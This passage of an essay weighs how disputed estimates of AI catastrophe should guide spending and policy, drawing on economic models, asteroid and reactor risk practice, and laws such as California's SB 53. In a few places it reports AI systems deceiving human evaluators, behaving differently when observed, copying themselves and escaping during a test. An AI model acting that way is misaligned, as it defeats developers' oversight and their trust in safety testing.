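Even if the guess is right, it doesn't make AI safety everybody's first priority. Spending $1 billion would save 82,000 people alive today in expectation, at about $12,000 each. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that one charity prevented the death of a young child for every $3,710 it spent on bednets. A donor who cared only about people alive today could reasonably choose the bednets. To put AI safety first, the donor would have to be more optimistic about what the spending achieves or count future generations.

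### Shrinking a poorly supported estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave another reason for caution in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging five. They expect a new restaurant to be roughly average, and three reviews are too few to change their minds much. Statisticians call this starting expectation a *prior*. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat claims about charities the same way, and he opposed the argument that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best because so much is at stake.

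Suppose that from experience a donor expects the value of an action to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value of one action at 10, with an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Bayes's rule averages the prior and the estimate, with more weight on the more precise one, so the donor's new expected value for the action is 10 ÷ (1 + s²).

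| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In a Pascal's mugging, the error is about as large as the claim. If the mugger claims a value of X and the error has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), or roughly 1/X, so his offer is worth less the more he promises. Karnofsky concluded that people are not nearly sceptical enough if they allow a 99.99% chance that a wild claim is wrong and then multiply the remaining 0.01% by the claimed payoff. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic about a decade later, worked out the mathematics for him.

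In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates, but he didn't think the bell curve was right for muggings. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives values above 10 a probability of less than one in 10^23, so the donor has almost ruled them out before hearing any evidence. With a fat-tailed prior, huge values are rare but believable, and the adjustment is much weaker.

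The same method can shrink a p(doom). Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.03%, the lowest of Freitas-Groff's averages from past cases, and then hears an estimate of 10%. If the sceptic considers the two equally reliable and averages them in log odds, the result is about 0.6%. If the new estimate's error is three times as wide as the prior's, the result is about 0.05%. A poorly supported estimate can therefore shrink a long way towards the prior, but never below it. Someone who wants to end up under Buffon's cutoff has to start with a prior below it, and must defend that prior against people who use other reference classes.

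The adjustment probably weakens estimates of what a particular donation or law would achieve even more, because those estimates have even less evidence behind them. Karnofsky didn't think it ruled out concern about AI. He went on to help lead Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

### How much future there is to save

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people overstate the value of reducing existential risk even if they are right about the danger. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same probability, r, of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds fv. This gain can't exceed the value of one century and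 doesn't depend on r.

The reason is that people who think humanity is in great danger should also expect its future to be short. The first two rows of the table follow this model. In the third, the danger nearly disappears after this century.

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries of survival | With this century's risk removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
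| 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |

Claims about trillions of future people therefore usually depend on something like the third row. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that there could be at least 10^16 future lives on Earth alone, supposing that a billion people live here at a time for a billion years. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be a hundred times as valuable as saving a million people. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad objects that such calculations confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over the whole period. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk would have to average less than two in a million per century. A person who thinks this century's risk is 5% must believe it will soon become tens of thousands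 of times smaller and stay that low.

Many people who worry about AI do expect a single dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence, after which a well-behaved superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats. That may be true, but it is a second forecast about a technology nobody has built, with even less evidence behind it than the forecast of extinction. Thorstad is right to ask for a separate argument. But his model does not reduce the value of the 8.2 billion people alive now, since they all count in the value of this century. A policy that cut a 5% extinction risk this century by a tenth would save 41 million of them in expectation.

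### Which arguments are Pascalian

A useful test of whether an argument resembles Pascal's wager is to divide the probability by a thousand and see whether the recommendation changes. Someone who supports an expensive law because it would reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9% should be much less enthusiastic if the true figures were 0.005% and 0.0049%. Their argument may be wrong, but it differs from Pascal's because it depends on how large the probability is. The same is true for a donor whose $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance of mattering, as long as the joint effort has a realistic chance of success and the donor would give to something else if it didn't.

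The argument becomes Pascalian when someone responds to each lower estimate of the probability by imagining a larger future. Someone who thought AI had a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone, but still wanted governments to halt it because so many people might one day live in other galaxies, would be reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal. So would someone who opposed any delay to AI, however dangerous it was, because a superintelligence might fill those galaxies with happy people sooner.

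The warnings of September 2026 involved much larger probabilities. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% should frighten even someone who cares only about their own family. Critics may well think the true figure is a thousand times lower, but that is a disagreement about the probability, and comparing Hubinger to Pascal doesn't show who is right.

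## What a given probability justifies: costs, asteroids and reactors

A government that accepts a 1% risk of extinction still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Economists have a simple rule for this. A safety measure is worth its cost if

cost < probability × loss × share of the risk removed

American agencies put a figure on the loss using the value of a statistical life, usually around $10 million. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate the value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs.

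If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 per person, or $10,000 a year, counting only people alive today. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $1,000 per person per year. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion a year, a little over 1% of the country's output. If the risk is 0.01%, the same measure is worth $10 per person, or $3.4 billion a year nationally.

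| Risk over ten years | Worth per person per year if the measure removes 10% of the risk | If it removes 1% | If it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.01% | $10 | $1 | 10 cents |

The value of a safety programme depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on the probability of catastrophe. Removing a hundredth of a 10% risk is worth the same as removing a tenth of a 1% risk. People argue much more about p(doom) than about what a given safety programme would achieve, but a tenfold error in either changes the justified budget tenfold.

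Governments can also start with a programme's cost and use the rule to work out how much the programme must reduce risk to be worthwhile. A programme that costs Americans $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by more than about 1 in 3.4 million. Officials can then judge whether the reduction is larger than that without knowing the exact probability.

The rule works less well for large risks because the value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small ones. People can't keep paying in proportion to the risk, because they run out of money. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is $1 million a person, which is more than most people have. A fixed value per life still limits the loss, so Weitzman's dismal theorem doesn't apply.

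### A test for the American government

Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, this comes to 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

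Shulman and Thornley list measures such as better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

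Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. All these results depend on how much the measures reduce the risk. To defend the figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is still a judgement. The programme would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

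The result is also weak evidence about AI on its own, because most of the money goes on preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would lower it by 1 in 10,000, well above the reduction needed.

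Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations partly for political reasons. If the loss of all future people counted in full, governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove them from office. Shulman and Thornley would rather let citizens decide how much they care. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

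### From 1% of GDP to 16%

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates much larger budgets for AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as that mortality risk.

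In Jones's model, people divide their income for a period of ten years between consumption and safety. At the end of the period they face a single risk of extinction,

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending on safety, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is a half, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times an American's yearly consumption, and future generations count for nothing. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

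| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

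The baseline result fails the simple rule, however. An American with an average income of $85,000 who spent 15.8% of it would pay about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade, to remove a third of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, where income covers all ten years but the value of life is 180 times a single year's consumption. If both are in ten-year units, the first dollar spent on safety yields only about 42 cents of benefit, and the optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Jones's 15.8% is then the right answer for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%.

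So anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could still defend spending on this scale, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would need to believe that safety spending works better than Jones assumes. A smaller budget of 1% of GDP would cost each American about $8,500 over ten years. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk or less than a hundredth of a 10% risk.

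Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, when Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school. He said he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is hard to dispute, because Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of global catastrophe from AI at under $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American, though AI companies have probably spent far more since then.

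Companies can't be expected to invest enough in safety on their own, because they bear only a small part of the loss if everyone dies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though its expected value is negative.

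### How much better could life get?

A safety budget assumes somebody will build powerful AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether people should use it at all if it might make them rich or kill them. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year of use. People should keep using it until

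value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. For an average American, the left-hand side is now about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

With today's consumption set at 1, Jones compares two ways to value a year in which someone consumes c. The first is 6 + ln c, which rises slowly but without limit. With this formula, the left-hand side reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. The second is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however much people consume. With this one, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher than today and the total risk has reached about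 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case.

The ceiling of 7 makes people cautious. Someone whose life is worth 6 a year can gain at most one more, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. In Jones's fuller model, the limit is about half that, because consumption also grows by 2% a year without AI. In the table, γ measures the curvature, with γ = 1 for the first formula and γ = 2 for the second.

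| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is much higher because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A person who cares about staying alive might accept a fairly large risk of dying now in exchange for those added years.

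Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about wealth. If the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner acting for all of humanity may prefer not to develop AI that can do every job. They find this changes only if the benefits of consumption have no upper limit, and even then the planner would spend a lot to make AI safer.

Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, since more people stand to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. This second result assumes that if humanity turns AI down now, it will never get the longer lives. If people could wait twenty years and build a safer system, later generations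 would lose almost nothing by the delay. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while people can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds the possibility of economic growth without advanced AI to Jones's model and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risks.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it then raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or when p is below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

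The 97% limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. With a 3% annual discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at such risks if people can reduce them first. When he allows for progress in safety research, the best delay is often a few months or years, and he favours a short pause once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. People who are old or ill should generally want a shorter delay than people who are young and comfortable.

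One reader of the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. The reply was that counting only existing people is part of a sensible view, not the whole of it. The calculation is still useful against people who assume that delay has no downside.

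### The share nobody has measured

Most of these models start from a guess about how much safety work achieves. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes this the main question. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a government promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1%. It also promises not to delay any advance by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up.

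Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example puts the risk at 75% over 18 months of unrestricted development. By the end, without any protection, the monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for this, each halving would take 2.9 months, and it would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, nobody could keep both promises.

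Another of Gan's papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), estimates the effect of moving companies' computing power from their customers to safety research. Customers lose the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during those 18 months. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The sum of the monthly risks falls by about half in both cases. So two people whose estimates of p(doom) differ threefold could agree on the share of this sum that a policy removes, as long as they agree on how productive safety research is. But Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity.

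The strongest complaint about the whole literature is Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a made-up probability would acquire authority once somebody put it into a cost-benefit calculation. The economists are fairly open about how little supports their inputs. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and Gan says that his results come from "risk judgments, rather than estimated catastrophe probabilities". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others simply assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm people.

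The estimated value of a safety programme depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If the risk over ten years could be from 0.1% to 10%, and a programme could remove from 1% to 50% of it, the programme is worth between $10 and $50,000 per person per year. No government can set a budget from that range, but it can reject both extremes, since spending nothing would be hard to defend even at $10 a person. Research into what makes AI safer would narrow the range as much as better forecasts of catastrophe would.

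### Asteroids

Astronomers have good estimates of both the probability and the share removed. They calculate an asteroid's path from repeated observations and well-tested laws of motion. At first they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a narrow strip of space on the day of a possible collision. In the simplest case, the chance of impact is the Earth's width, about 12,700 kilometres, divided by the length of the strip. If the strip is 1.27 million kilometres long, the chance is 1%. New observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Usually the next few observations leave the Earth outside the strip, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

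The asteroid 2024 YR4, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk, followed this pattern. A telescope in Chile found it in December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and appeared to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. That chance passed 1% in late January 2025, NASA put it at 3.1% on February 18, and by February 24 it had fallen to 0.004%. The 3.1% wasn't a mistake, because if astronomers are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3% chance of impact will miss.

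Space agencies and astronomers had agreed in advance what to do.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time of possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | above 1% | over 10 metres | any |
| Start planning missions to deflect it | above 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |
| Start preparing people on the ground | above 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |

The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its warning about the asteroid YR4 two days after the chance of an impact passed 1%. Nobody built a rocket or evacuated a city. At 1%, the agreed response is mainly to tell people, plan and keep tracking the asteroid, which costs very little compared with the loss of a city.

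Many p(doom) estimates are well above 1%, and the possible loss is thousands of times larger. If the asteroid rule applied to AI, governments would have started planning long ago. But the rule works partly because a few more weeks of telescope observations usually settle whether an asteroid will hit. With AI, forecasters might disagree as much as before even after more observation. Astronomers also know that an asteroid's path can be changed, because in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Nobody has run a comparable test of whether a safety method would control a superintelligence.

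### Reactors

Nuclear engineers, like people who worry about AI, have to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They do this by breaking each accident into smaller failures that are common enough to count.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100, and the operators fail to restore power soon enough in one case out of ten. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. The yearly chance that the core overheats for this reason is 1/20 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in two million. Engineers draw up many such sequences and add their probabilities.

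The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two generators fail independently. If one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, both fail about once in every 900 times they are needed. The yearly chance of an accident is then roughly one in 185,000, about eleven times as high as with independent failures. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once, and three reactors melted down.

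The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, or about one in two million a year, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. In practice, regulators mostly use a simpler target of no more than one instance of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A plant that misses the target doesn't automatically have to close, but the commission will not normally consider a change to a plant that raises the yearly chance of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000.

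We can roughly check these calculations against history. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the target, although American regulators would never have licensed Chernobyl's design. The calculations were evidently too optimistic for some plants, but not by a factor of a thousand.

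The AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's ensemble put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a year at 0.01%. On that forecast, an average person's risk of dying that way would be at least 1 in 100,000. AI would then fail a standard that Americans have applied to nuclear power for forty years, because that risk is at least 20 times what the commission's goal allows for people who live near a reactor.

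The forecast rests on far less evidence than a reactor study, though. A generator has a known job, and engineers can start it a thousand times to see how often it fails, but nobody can break an AI system down into components with known failure rates. Copies of the same model are also likely to fail in the same way, so using one to watch another may add much less safety than a second generator does. Unlike a generator, an AI system may also try to get around the safety system. Shulman and Thornley mention experiments in which AI systems used camera trickery to deceive human evaluators or behaved differently under observation to avoid penalties. If a system can do that, a thousand successful tests are weaker evidence than they would be for a generator.

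Nuclear regulators have also had time to learn from small failures. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI incidents often have no clear category. For example, if a model copied itself to another computer without becoming more capable, it wouldn't be obvious how alarmed anyone should be.

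### National risk registers

Some governments list the risks that might seriously harm the country, from floods to terrorism, and rank them by likelihood and impact. British officials plan for the "reasonable worst case" of each, the worst version that still seems plausible after excluding highly unlikely variations. For pandemic influenza, they assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or about 750,000 deaths. They based such figures on past pandemics and expert judgement.

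Britain had correctly expected a terrible pandemic and had not underestimated its scale. Covid-19 killed about 230,000 people there, far fewer than the reasonable worst case for influenza. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the country had prepared for a disease that people would not spread before they felt ill. People did spread Covid-19 before they felt ill, so the preparations were ineffective against it.

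AI fits the register badly. Mengesha and colleagues report that the confidential assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000. The AI models' forecast of 0.01% for the next year is ten times this minimum. However, most forecasters expect the greatest danger more than two years from now, and officials treat AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, not as a possible emergency of its own. A reasonable worst case also leaves out the most extreme outcomes by design. That is sensible for floods, where those outcomes add little to the average loss, but they may account for most of the expected deaths from AI.

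Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in each AI disaster, instead of ranking the disasters by likelihood. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to notice, and some agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. The team applied this approach to loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, whether the aim was to help in as many situations as possible or to avoid harmful side effects. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and had no substitute for any of those 12.

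The ratings are very preliminary, since the researchers did the rating themselves and no capability had more than two raters. The method lets officials choose what to prepare without first agreeing on p(doom). But they can't use it to decide how much to spend, because an emergency team that costs $10 million a year and a national system for monitoring computer chips may both be useful in every scenario. To choose between them, officials still have to estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

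## AI policy when the odds are disputed

Governments have had to act while forecasters still disagree. By December 2026, California had a law on catastrophic AI risk, and members of Congress had proposed measures ranging from outside audits to a ban on superintelligence. Each approach relies on some belief about how likely a catastrophe is, though often a much weaker one than its opponents assume.

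### Defences that help in any case

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harms it can't foresee. Most of the defences they propose lie outside the AI model. A model has no information about whether the persuasive email it writes will go to customers or to fraud victims, so they would rather improve email filters and browser warnings, which catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also want early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government.

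People can support these measures even if they think the risk of extinction is zero. Email filters are worth having just to stop ordinary fraud, and better defences against engineered viruses also help against natural ones. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with limiting powerful models to a few companies. They expect the cost of training a model of any given ability to keep falling, so a restriction that covers a handful of companies today would eventually have to cover thousands of people. Until then, everyone's safety would depend on those few companies not failing.

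These measures may be far too weak if the risk is high. A filter works well against criminals with limited time and skill, but less well against a system that finds a new route whenever defenders close an old one. If the risk of extinction is 10% and resilience removes a tenth of it, 9% remains, or about 740 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has justified the 10%, and that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt. But then their advice is less neutral between estimates than it looks, because resilience is worth having on any estimate but is enough only if the risk is low or the danger grows slowly.

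### Evidence before restrictions

California is making AI companies disclose more before it decides whether to restrict them. The state first considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that companies publish their safety practices, that outsiders test the models, and that the state collect reports of incidents. It cited the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades hid what it knew about the dangers of smoking.

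Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

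The law's threshold is fifty people, so its definition covers extinction but also disasters on the scale of a plane crash, which are much easier to take seriously. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 million in damage more likely than not by 2050, but gave a far lower probability to one that kills a tenth of humanity. A legislator who considers the forecast for the larger disaster worthless can still vote for the law because of the smaller one.

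SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no power to block a model. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether a developer must report an escape during a test, such as the one at OpenAI.

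In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure laws would produce evidence that legislators could use to write better rules later.

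By June 2026, when the essay appeared, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking threatened banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei now wanted AI to be regulated like aircraft, with mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. However, Mythos was evidence about hacking, and Amodei wrote only that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". For loss of control, the proposal therefore still relied partly on a forecast.

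The case for gathering evidence first requires only a weak assumption about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a disclosure law costs companies $10 million a year. If we value a life at $10 million, the law is worthwhile if it prevents one death a year, and we can defend it without estimating that probability. But the case also requires the assumption that clear evidence will appear before the catastrophe does, which is much harder to defend.

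The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may commit themselves to rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. If a safety study takes 18 months and companies release a major model every six months, the study will describe a model three generations old. The report adds that models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so even a timely test may reveal less than it seems to.

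### How much evidence is enough

Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen colleagues, including Narayanan, wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They proposed that policy depend on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, such as a search engine. They also recommended acting in the meantime, through more transparency, ways of detecting dangers early, and a plan made in advance for which evidence would lead to which policy.

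Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such proposals in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish, researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to measure, and an unprecedented danger has not yet produced anything to measure. They point out that tobacco companies also used to call for more research. They list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find evidence, such as registering powerful models, documenting them and reporting incidents. They think a plausible danger is enough to justify rules of this kind.

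The two groups want fairly similar disclosure laws, so their dispute matters most when a government is deciding whether to block a model. Waiting for proof of marginal risk harms the public if the danger is real, while acting on a plausible danger harms companies and their customers if it turns out to be imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state must justify restrictions to the people it restricts supports a stricter standard of proof, but the size of the possible loss supports a looser one.

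Marginal risk is a good test for some dangers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later settle on a deadlier weapon, but researchers can repeat the exercise with newer models. They can't run a similar test for a superintelligence that escapes control, because there is no existing tool to compare it with. Always requiring proof of marginal risk would be reasonable for biological weapons but might never allow a government to act against loss of control.

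### Rules that wait for a trigger

Under a conditional rule, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if AI reaches a certain ability. Karnofsky, who calls such rules if-then commitments, gives the example of an AI that could help somebody make and release a biological weapon. A developer might promise not to deploy such a model until it has safeguards that would stop this misuse. People can support the rule without agreeing on when such an AI will arrive, or whether it ever will. Someone who thinks it has a one in a million chance of existing can accept the rule and expect it never to apply.

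Anthropic acted on a promise of this kind in May 2025. It gave Claude Opus 4 stricter security and safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons, although it hadn't shown that the model had. A conditional rule therefore needs a standard of proof as well as a capability threshold, since a rule that applies when a company can't exclude a danger takes effect much earlier than one that requires the danger to be demonstrated.

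These rules rely on testers recognising a dangerous ability before it does serious harm, rather than on a belief about probability. If tests catch a dangerous model four times in five, and the misses are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five dangerous models gets through. Mengesha and colleagues add that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Without verification and enforcement, competition usually overrides voluntary restraint. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to check and enforce the companies' promises, and to decide which officials will act, and with what powers, well before a model crosses a threshold.

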